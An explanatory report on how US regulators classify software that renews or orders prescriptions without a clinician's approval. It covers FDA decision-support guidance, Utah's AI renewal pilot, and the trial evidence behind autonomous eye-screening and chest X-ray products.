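# Autonomous Prescribing: How Regulators Treat Software That Moves from Advising to Ordering Treatment

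## What it means for software to prescribe

Autonomous prescribing is the use of software to authorise a prescription drug, or to set its dose, for an individual patient without a human first deciding or approving that case. Most medical software only provides decision support, which means it gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Regulators in many places place few requirements on it. By contrast, American state and federal laws have limited prescribing to licensed professionals for more than 100 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions*.

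Some insulin pumps adjust doses by themselves, and in January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The company plans to stop having physicians review renewals in advance once the software meets agreed benchmarks. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in early November.

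Whether such software "prescribes" depends on which parts of prescribing it takes over, and signing the prescription is only the last of them.

### From assessment to monitoring

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has had high blood pressure at several visits, and her doctor is considering starting her on lisinopril, a common and inexpensive tablet. *Appropriate Prescribing of Medications* (Pollock, Bazaldua and Dobbie, 2007) describes a method that the World Health Organization recommends for such cases. The doctor defines the problem, sets an objective for treatment, selects a drug, starts it with the right details, gives the patient instructions and warnings, and regularly evaluates the treatment, including whether to stop it.

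The assessment covers her blood pressure, her other illnesses and the medicines she already takes. It also includes a blood test, because lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels, especially in people whose kidneys work poorly. Software can do much of this. A chatbot can take a history, and a records program can pull up old test results.

The next step is to decide whether to give a drug, which one, how much, how often and for how long. Decision-support software has an established role in this step. In January 2026 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave examples of such software, including a program that matches a patient's diagnosis to current hypertension guidelines and one that warns clinicians against giving a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of blood-pressure drug, to someone with asthma.

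Authorisation is the legal act. The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* lets pharmacists dispense drugs that are unsafe without professional supervision only on a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill that practitioner has authorised. Authorisation is hard to see in ordinary practice because the same doctor chooses the treatment and signs the prescription. *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, does not list it separately and puts the clinician's choice of drug, dose, frequency and duration under "ordering".

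Software separates the decision to prescribe from its authorisation. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription renewal by AI in the state carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol physicians set for the system. Under a protocol, an order can carry a physician's name even if no physician has read it.

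The order then goes to a pharmacist, who checks it for interactions and allergies. A check like this, by a second person or system before the drug reaches the patient, is called verification. Alerts help the pharmacist with it and can also help the doctor earlier on. In one of the FDA's examples, a program flags low potassium when a clinician orders the heart drug digoxin. Dispensing, the counting and labelling of tablets, involves little judgement about treatment, so a machine that does it raises few of the questions discussed here.

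Monitoring lasts as long as the treatment. The doctor rechecks the patient's blood pressure and potassium, asks about the dry cough that lisinopril gives some people, and continues, adjusts or stops the drug. Software can remind the doctor that a test is due, but to act at this step it would have to order the test or change the dose itself.

### Initial prescription, refill, renewal and dose change

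The doctor prescribes 10 milligrams a day, 90 tablets, with three refills. This is the initial prescription, the first authorisation of this drug for this patient, and it covers 360 days. When the first bottle runs out, the patient asks the pharmacy for the next one, and nobody needs to contact the doctor. This is a refill, a further supply under an authorisation that is still valid.

After the last authorised bottle, the patient needs a renewal. Gomez (2026) explains in *Refill vs Renewal*, a guide for patients of a US Army hospital, that the provider must then evaluate the patient's condition and write a new prescription. Pharmacies often start the process with an electronic request. On the Surescripts network, which carries prescriptions between clinicians and pharmacies, the prescriber answers "approved" if she grants the number of refills the pharmacy requested and changes nothing else.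 If she grants a different number, she answers "approved with changes".

People often confuse refills with renewals. Newspapers write of AI "refills" in Utah, and so does the state office that supervises them, although the software there issues renewals. The difference has legal effects. The Texas Medical Board's *What if a prescriber is just approving a refill* covers doctors' duty to look a patient up in the state's prescription monitoring program, a database that helps them spot misuse of controlled drugs. The prescriber does not have to do this for a true refill, but does for a prescription reissued without any change, because the board counts it as a new prescription.

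Renewing a prescription electronically can look like paperwork, but the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), in its guidance for family doctors, treats renewal requests as clinical decisions rather than clerical ones. It gives the cautionary example of a patient with a persistent infection who gets "refill" antibiotics without a fresh examination. A doctor who relies on a telephone report cannot tell whether the cause is a virus, which the antibiotic will not treat, or a resistant bacterium that is about to do serious harm.

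Long-term blood-pressure treatment is less risky than that, but it still carries some risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that renewals are relatively low in risk, but that a patient's lab values might call for adjusting the medicine or stopping it. If the woman's potassium has risen over the year, another 360 days of lisinopril could hurt her.

A dose change alters the amount or frequency of a drug that the patient already takes. Utah's renewal pilots separate dose changes from renewals, leaving new prescriptions and changes of dose or frequency to physicians. The two are harder to separate in practice, because anyone who renews a 10-milligram dose has also concluded that 10 milligrams is still the right amount. Software that may renew a prescription but not adjust it still has to detect when an adjustment is due and hand the case to a human clinician,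 a step known as escalation.

### A scale of autonomy

The same renewal can pass through software in very different ways. Five levels are enough to describe the cases that regulators have faced.

| Level | What the software does with the lisinopril renewal | When a clinician looks at the case |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Displays the latest blood pressure and potassium results | Before deciding, with no suggestion on the screen |
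| Recommends | Suggests renewing at 10 milligrams | Before deciding whether to follow the suggestion |
| Acts after approval | Completes the order and sends it once a clinician agrees | Before the order leaves |
| Acts with later review | Sends the order to the pharmacy | Afterwards, for every order |
| Acts with sampled review | Sends the order to the pharmacy | Afterwards, for a fraction of orders |

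Software acts autonomously when no human has decided or approved the case, which begins at "acts with later review". Before that level, a clinician has the chance to stop a wrong order before it reaches the pharmacy. From that level on, the clinician can only discover the mistake afterward and try to limit the harm, perhaps when the patient has already been taking the tablets for a week. Reviewing only a sample of orders provides even less protection. Utah's plan for the pilots that start new treatments requires, at the last stage, monthly audits of at least 10 percent of volume, plus a review of every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. Up to nine in ten of the other orders could go out without a physician ever reading them.

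Many discussions of the subject use terms from the American Medical Association (AMA) that do not line up with this scale. The AMA maintains the CPT codes that American clinicians use to report and bill their services, and in May 2026 its editorial panel revised the software categories in *CPT Appendix S*. "Assistive" software supplies clinically relevant data without interpreting it. "Augmentative" software produces a score, index or classification for the clinician to use. "Autonomous" software reaches a clinically meaningful interpretation on its own, and the AMA divides it into three levels.

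At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician must accept or reject it, so a product can carry the AMA's label "autonomous" even though a doctor makes every decision. Level II software acts unless someone stops it, and must give a reasonable opportunity to do so. For the woman on lisinopril, that might mean an alert telling her doctor that the renewal will go out tomorrow morning. If the doctor is on holiday and never opens the alert, nobody has approved the renewal, so the software has acted autonomously under the stricter definition. Level III software starts treatment by itself and continues until a clinician intervenes, with physicians reviewing its performance, typically over many interventions. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has already accepted 43 billing codes classified this way,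 up from one in 2021, including some for insulin dosing, though a billing code does not give a company permission to sell a product.

Both vocabularies assume that a clinician who looks at a case really examines it. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong or, in the FDA's wording, to "over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. A doctor who approves the lisinopril renewal despite a high potassium result in the record makes the first kind of error. A doctor who never thinks of potassium because the software did not mention it makes the second. The FDA adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, since the user has no time to weigh other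 information. Renewals are seldom urgent, so this concern applies less to them, but if the bias is still strong, "acts after approval" offers less protection than it appears to.

### Products and practitioners

In the United States, the FDA regulates products, including drugs and medical devices. Software alone can be a medical device if its purpose is diagnosis or treatment. States license and discipline physicians, pharmacists and nurses. The Federation of State Medical Boards, quoted in Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, traces this arrangement to the Tenth Amendment, under which states make laws to protect their citizens' health and safety.

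Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the federal statute on drugs and devices may "limit or interfere with" a health care practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition. A cardiologist who uses a lawfully sold monitor for a purpose not mentioned on its label is practising medicine, which the states regulate. This provision protects practitioners, and only when the device is already lawful to sell. Its wording does not exempt a product from the statute because the product does a practitioner's work.

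Software that renews lisinopril resembles both a product and a practitioner. A company designs it and supplies the same program to every patient, so one fault can recur thousands of times. Such faults are usually addressed by testing before sale and recalls afterwards. The program also takes a history, judges whether the drug still suits the patient and issues an order, which is the kind of work states examine and license people to do. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the FDA's approach suits narrow tools, such as a program that reads CT scans, whose performance can be measured on a finite set of tasks. To him, a generative model that can interpret laboratory results, work out doses and counsel patients seems closer to a human practitioner.

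The parties in Utah have each taken the position that suits them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would make it a matter for the state. Bressman replies that the product meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. The Utah Office of AI Policy maintains that its agreements relax only state rules and leave the FDA's jurisdiction unchanged. If that is right, a company could have the state's full approval and still be selling an unauthorised device.

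Federal drug law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", but states issue the licences. This raises the question of whether a state could make a program such a practitioner by licensing it. Bressman points to a bill in Congress that would allow AI to prescribe with a state's approval, and infers that without it the law is, at minimum, unsettled. Utah has avoided a direct test by keeping a licensed physician's name on every order.

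### Device risk classes

When the FDA treats software as a device, the requirements for its maker depend on risk. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes three classes. Class I devices, such as manual toothbrushes, pose low to moderate risk and are subject only to general controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and adverse event reporting. Class II devices pose moderate to high risk and are also subject to special controls written for the particular type of device, such as performance standards, labelling requirements or surveillance after sale. Class III devices pose high risk and include those that sustain life. Their makers must obtain premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review.

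Makers of non-exempt class I and II devices file a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New software often has no such equivalent. Federal law automatically puts a new type of device in class III, even if its risk is low. The FDA can move a new type of low- or moderate-risk device out of class III through the De Novo route, which creates a category that later products can use.

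Intended use matters as much as the technology. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, which is intended for cutting tissue in general but may also have a narrower indication, such as making incisions in the cornea. Similarly, two companies could sell nearly identical software for renewing blood-pressure prescriptions, one to help a doctor work through requests and the other to answer them itself. The FDA would have to assess different risks for each. The first product might not be a medical device, because Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition.

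## How the FDA separates decision support from medical devices

Congress made that exclusion in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation to industry (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists all five. Four have little to do with choosing a treatment and cover hospital administration, healthy-lifestyle products, patient records, and the storage or display of data. The fifth is decision support, which is not a device under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if it meets four conditions. Its developer can then sell it without going to the FDA.

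### The four conditions

The software must have all of these characteristics:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
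4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The conditions on data are easy to apply at the extremes. A potassium level in the record of the woman on lisinopril is medical information, but software that calculates that level from the laboratory test's raw signal is a device. Blood pressure is harder to classify because patients often measure it at home, and under the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), repeated measurements can amount to a "pattern" that only device software may analyse. The FDA describes a continuum between one reading and constant monitoring but does not specify where on it a pattern begins.

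The FDA's examples clarify a little which data count as a pattern. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consultancy Innolitics, includes them in full. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings does not qualify as non-device decision support because hourly readings are a pattern. Software that predicts a hospital admission from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure also fails to qualify, but the FDA gives other reasons and does not object to the data. A week of once-daily home readings would therefore probably be acceptable.

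The recommendation condition covers only software that advises health care professionals, whom the FDA defines as people licensed, registered or certified by a state or another authority. This includes nurses and pharmacists but not patients. Under the agency's reading of "recommendations", the software may not issue a specific output or directive, and it may not be intended to replace or direct the professional's judgement. It may, for example, offer a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat.

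Independent review matters most for software that moves towards prescribing. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The screen should also show the facts about the individual patient and note anything missing from the record.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much information software may have to give a doctor so that she can check its recommendations. Software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease is not a device, because it names the guidelines it follows, explains how the patient fits their criteria and flags missing data. Software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies is a device. Its use is not urgent, but the doctor cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match her patient.

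The FDA's criteria concern what the developer intends the software to make possible. Software therefore does not become a device because a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading it, provided she had the means and the time to check. This leaves room for automation bias. The FDA partly accounts for that bias by considering how automated the software is, and it notes that some developers may need to run usability tests.

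Congress did not extend the exemption to software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class. It also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to withdraw the exemption, after notice and a comment period, from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

The statutory conditions have stayed the same since 2016, but the FDA has changed its reading of them. Its September 2022 guidance, available in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, was strict about recommendations. It excluded many outputs from the exemption, including a single named treatment, a treatment plan for a particular patient, and even a score for the risk of a disease. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that a user who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without looking at other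 information than a user who has to choose from a list.

Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that this departed unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes a more practical objection from Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner. He feared that developers might limit what their products could do to avoid the cost and uncertainty of device regulation.

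The FDA published its revision on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual given the size of the changes. Martin Makary, then the commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition |
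| A risk score | Fails the recommendation condition | The FDA tolerates a score for future cardiovascular events, but not one for the next 24 hours |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail both the recommendation and the review conditions | Fail the review condition |
| Automation bias | A reason to exclude single answers as well as urgent uses | A factor in the review condition only, with no warning about single answers |
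| Explaining the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The change on urgent decisions is smaller than it looks. Faruq and Deoras explained that the FDA had dropped urgency from the recommendation condition but would still consider it under independent review, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to examine the basis of the advice. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device under either version. The first January text still referred to the old rule. Lawyers writing in National Law Review noticed this within two days and guessed that it was an oversight, and the FDA reissued the guidance without the reference on January 29.

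The revision on single recommendations matters more for prescribing, and it is an odd compromise. The FDA still maintains that software that names one treatment is a device, but it has announced that in some cases it does not intend to enforce the legal requirements for devices. This policy, called enforcement discretion, leaves the requirements themselves in place.

Enforcement discretion is much less secure for a developer than an exemption, though the two may feel the same. The exemption is in a statute, while enforcement discretion is in a guidance document that, by its own terms, does not bind the FDA or the public and gives nobody any rights. A later commissioner could withdraw the guidance as quickly as Makary introduced it.

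The policy's scope is also unclear. As National Law Review points out, the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether an option is the only clinically appropriate one. One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors can often choose among several antibiotics for the same infection, so the FDA either has only a narrow group of patients in mind or means to interpret "only" loosely.

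### One product in four versions

Suppose a company sells several versions of software for treating high blood pressure. They all read diagnoses, test results and current medicines from the patient's record, so they all satisfy the conditions on data.

**The software lists options for a doctor.** The screen shows several suitable drugs, the guideline supporting each one, and a note that the last potassium result is eight months old. The FDA gives almost the same example with cholesterol-lowering drugs. This version is not a device, but it could become one if the company removed the guidelines and the note, because the doctor could no longer check the advice.

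**It names one drug.** The screen now shows only lisinopril, 10 milligrams. That is a specific treatment output, so the software is a device. The FDA will not enforce device requirements if lisinopril is the only appropriate choice. That is doubtful for many patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, because doctors can start with any of several classes of drug. The company would have a better argument about renewals, where the doctor has less to decide. If a patient has done well on lisinopril for a year and her tests are normal, continuing it may be the only appropriate choice.

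The FDA's guidance has no example of software that drafts an order for a doctor to sign. The closest example is software that writes a treatment plan, including possible medicines, for a patient with cognitive impairment. The FDA tolerates that software on the understanding that a professional will review, revise and finalise the plan. A drafted order could qualify on the same terms if the drug is the only appropriate one and the doctor can see why the software chose it. But the FDA also weighs the level of automation, and it would be hard to argue that a doctor who signs forty drafted orders with one button has independently reviewed them.

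**The software sends the order itself.** The doctor receives no recommendation and has nothing to review before the order reaches the pharmacy, so this version fails both the recommendation and review conditions. It does not qualify for enforcement discretion either, because the FDA offers that only to software that meets all the other conditions. Auditing the order afterward would not help, because the exemption is for software that assists a clinician with a decision, and the decision would already have been made.

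If the company sold all four functions as one package, the FDA would still assess those that are devices, so including the harmless list would not exempt the automatic order from assessment.

### Software for patients

Software that advises patients cannot use the exemption, however cautious its advice, because Congress wrote it for recommendations to health care professionals. The FDA's guidance treats such software as a device, including a program that helps a person with diabetes calculate a mealtime insulin dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and planned exercise. That program does not qualify for the exemption because its user is not a professional and because the decision is urgent.

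Not every health app needs FDA review, because the agency has separate policies, including one on mobile medical apps, under which it does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk functions. A patient-facing program would have to qualify under one of these policies to avoid those requirements.

A renewal chatbot like the one Utah is testing has both problems, because it deals directly with the patient and, once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, acts alone. The physician's name on the order doesn't change this analysis if she approved only a general protocol, because she received no recommendation about that patient.

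The software's regulatory status is less clear while a physician still authorises each request. The part that prepares the case for her resembles the drafted order above, so the company could argue for the same lenient treatment. It would lose that argument once physicians stopped reviewing requests in advance, even if the code had not changed.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Neither statement shows whether a chatbot already in use needs authorisation. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Inquirer whether they had requested authorisation.

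The FDA has begun to consider how it would review such products. On August 18, 2026, it released a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, in which it proposes judging risk on two scales. The first measures how independently a function acts. It runs from information that doesn't direct anyone to act, to information that does, to supervised action, to fully autonomous action (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The second measures the consequences of a wrong output (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

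Software that renews prescriptions by itself would be at the top of the independence scale, whatever the drug. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner would rank higher on the consequences scale than wrongly renewing an allergy tablet. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that patient-facing functions may also need stronger controls, because people without medical training are less able to recognise errors.

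The paper's categories of activity suit prescribing software better than the 2016 exemption, which only separates devices from everything else. The FDA's position has also shifted. According to MedTech Dive, the paper puts a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event in its lowest category. Four years earlier, the agency considered such a score too directive to count as decision support.

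For premarket review, the FDA suggests testing a product's competencies. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) compares this to how doctors train and get licensed. The agency would evaluate the finished product, not the general-purpose model underneath it. The FDA's announcement mentions benchmark tests and clinical confirmation. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA's paper also includes questions about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

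None of this is binding yet. The FDA says on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. The comment period ended on October 19.

The AMA has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. In general terms, this agrees with the FDA's approach. Classifying particular tasks by risk is harder. The AMA has warned that prescription renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", so it would presumably oppose classifying them as low-risk because they continue an earlier decision.

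The FDA has reportedly started letting some companies offer generative AI products to patients without standard marketing authorisation. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot with Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind, which must send the FDA data on how their products perform. Critics object that the companies largely set their own safety limits. The article is a brief second-hand account on a health-technology site, so the terms of the pilot remain uncertain. It does not name Doctronic among the participants.

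### Is renewal software a device or the practice of medicine?

Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine. They have a reasonable case, because state licences cover renewing prescriptions. Doctronic also runs a telehealth service, whose doctors take the cases that the chatbot cannot handle. A defender could therefore describe the company as a medical practice that has reorganised its work, and the FDA does not regulate how medical practices do that.

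On the other hand, device law depends on a product's purpose, and Doctronic's product is intended for treatment. The FDA has already authorised, as devices, software that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor and pumps that adjust insulin doses, even though doctors also diagnose and set doses. Some experts told the Inquirer that Doctronic had moved into an area the FDA regulates.

The 2016 exemption considerably strengthens the case for treating autonomous prescribing software as a device. Congress exempted decision support from device law where a professional can check the advice. If software that acts without a professional were also exempt, as the practice of medicine, a company whose program is a device because it names one drug to a doctor could avoid FDA regulation by having the program prescribe the drug without her. It is hard to believe that Congress intended that result.

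State and federal rules can also apply together. A surgeon needs a state licence, and the makers of her instruments must still comply with FDA rules. To avoid FDA regulation entirely, Doctronic would have to show that its program is the practitioner rather than an instrument. The FDA's definition of a health care professional gives that argument little support, because it covers only licensed, registered or certified individuals.

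The statutory text better supports federal jurisdiction, but that has little practical effect unless the FDA acts. The Inquirer reported that the agency had indicated it would take a hands-off approach under the current administration. That approach is less dependable than the enforcement discretion in the January guidance, because the guidance lists in writing which products the FDA would leave alone. The list does not include chatbots that renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval.

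## Diagnosis without a doctor: eye screening and normal chest X-rays

Regulators have sometimes let a company remove the clinician from a decision when the company asked first and provided evidence. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In March 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Neither product orders treatment, but their approvals show what regulators have accepted in place of a doctor's judgement.

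### How IDx-DR works in a clinic

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). IDx-DR moves the examination to the primary care office, where these patients already go.

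A staff member photographs each eye twice, centring one picture on the optic disc and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The software checks picture quality within seconds and prompts the operator to retake the pictures if they are poor. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times. Separate algorithms then look for particular signs of disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings into one result.

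According to the FDA's announcement, reprinted in Drug Discovery and Development, the doctor receives either "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected", with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional, or a negative result, with an instruction to rescreen in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the images. "More than mild" means damage beyond a fixed point on an established severity scale, or swelling at the macula.

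### The pivotal trial

IDx, the developer, enrolled 900 adults at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. All had diabetes, and none had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training, so the trial tested the product roughly as clinics would use it.

To check the software's answers, a certified photographer took a second, wider set of stereoscopic photographs of each participant, as well as a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs without knowing the software's result, and the majority decided. Ordinary specialist examinations would have been too unreliable for this comparison. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists caught only 33, 34 and 73 percent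 of the patients who had the disease by the same grading scale.

IDx had discussed two targets with the FDA in advance. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, had to exceed 85 percent. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5 percent. The software's sensitivity was 87.2 percent, and its specificity was 90.7 percent after a correction for deliberately recruiting higher-risk patients.

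The software's pass on sensitivity was less clear-cut than those numbers suggest. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the target. But the software rarely missed severe cases. It caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease. When the readers also used the retinal scans, they counted 51 such patients, and the software missed four of them.

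These calculations exclude 73 of the 892 participants who completed all procedures. Forty had no complete grading from the reading centre, and the software rejected the images of the other 33. Ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic sent such patients home without a referral, the software's effective sensitivity would fall to about 83 percent. Black participants made up 28 percent of the analysed group and 47 percent of the excluded group, although Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the two.

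IDx paid for the trial and is listed among its authors' affiliations. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and withheld the results from the company until the end, which reduces the risk of bias but does not eliminate it.

Later results show that the measured sensitivity of IDx-DR depends on the standard it is compared with. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, describes a test of the software in a Dutch diabetes programme, where three retinal specialists graded the images. Its sensitivity was 91 percent under one set of grading criteria and 68 percent under another.

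### Missed and false referrals per 1,000 patients

The trial recruited extra higher-risk patients, which raised the share with disease, so its overall prevalence is a poor guide to an ordinary clinic. Of the 500 analysed participants who joined without that extra recruitment, 97 (about 20 percent) had more than mild retinopathy. Across the trial, the software detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The table applies these raw results to 1,000 patients with usable images, at 20 percent prevalence and at 10 percent.

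| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Caught | Missed | False referrals | Correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 200 | 175 | 25 | 84 | 716 |
| 10 percent | 100 | 87 | 13 | 94 | 806 |

Of every 1,000 patients with usable images, 741 would get a negative result at 20 percent prevalence, and about 25 of those (one in 30) would have disease the software missed. Roughly one of the 25 would have vision-threatening disease visible in photographs. About a third of referrals would be unnecessary, rising to more than half at 10 percent prevalence, even with no change in how the software performs. About 40 additional patients, whose images were unusable, would get no result.

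### The FDA's decision and its conditions

IDx filed its De Novo request on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it on April 11. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the decision, which put the product in class II under a new category, "retinal diagnostic software device". The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it allows the software to be used with only one model of camera.

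The FDA named false negatives as the principal risk. It accepted that risk because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what the first one missed. It also expected the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend to everyone with diabetes to catch some of the missed cases. The second argument is weaker because the main reason for putting the device in primary care is that so many patients skip that examination.

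The special controls also apply to any later product in the category. Developers must test their software under the expected conditions of use and measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. They must provide a training programme, show that it works, and write a protocol that defines which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, any such change requires a new submission to the FDA before the changed version is sold.

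IDx tested consistency by putting 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each. Twenty-three got the same result every time, and one got the same result nine times out of ten.

The label must warn that the device does not screen for other diseases. In the pivotal trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. An ophthalmologist looking at the same eyes might have noticed the enlargement, but the FDA had authorised the device to screen for only one disease.

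### ChestLink and the choice of threshold

Oxipit's product also has a narrow task, which is to identify chest X-rays so clearly normal that no radiologist needs to see them. If its confidence is high enough, the software writes the final report. According to its intended use statement, "The study is not reported on by a trained radiologist." Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist as before. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, by the British consultancy Hardian Health, quotes this wording and suggests "partial autonomy" as a better description than the company's "fully autonomous".

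Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for confining the software to normal films. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and they know the patient's history, while the software has only the image.

The threshold determines how much work the software saves and how much disease it misses. With a strict threshold, the software clears few films but misses few abnormal ones, and Oxipit set ChestLink's to favour sensitivity heavily. Another system, tested on Indian data, was set the other way. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* that it cleared 99.8 percent of about a million films and missed a third of the 3,033 abnormal ones.

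According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 films under supervision before its certification, with a sensitivity of 99 percent and no clinically relevant errors. The company requires each hospital to start with an audit of old films, followed by a supervised period. Hardian Health pointed out at the time that no peer-reviewed evaluation was available and that European rules did not require the company to publish its data. The public could read the FDA's reasoning about IDx-DR in detail, but had to take the evidence for ChestLink largely on trust until outside researchers tested it.

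### How often ChestLink clears an abnormal film

*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ChestLink on 9,579 films from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. ChestLink correctly cleared 1,692 films, or 17.7 percent. It also wrongly cleared nine films with significant findings, including four slightly enlarged hearts and a small collection of fluid around a lung. It missed no lung masses or collapsed lungs.

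The low number of misses depends on a second reading. ChestLink and the original radiologists disagreed on 156 cleared films, and two radiologists then judged 147 of those findings to be insignificant or overdiagnosed. They may well be right, since many were old rib fractures and the like. But the researchers did not re-examine most of the images that both ChestLink and the original radiologist had called normal, so the results would not include any disease that both missed there. Oxipit collaborated on the study and supplied the program that sorted the radiologists' reports.

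A Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, used a stricter standard that counted even minor findings as abnormal. Plesner, Müller and colleagues had three chest radiologists label the films of 1,529 patients at four hospitals. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1 percent. The hospitals' own reports had identified only 72.3 percent.

The software achieved this sensitivity by sending more than nine films in ten to a human. A program that flagged every film would have scored 100 percent, so the result doesn't show that the software reads X-rays better than radiologists do. It correctly cleared 120 films, or 7.8 percent of the total. RSNA (2023), the radiology society that published the study, gives a rate of 11.6 percent for outpatients, who are more often healthy. The software also cleared ten abnormal films, so about one in 13 of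 its "normal" reports was wrong by the strict standard. One of the ten was critical, a subtle sign of pneumonia according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

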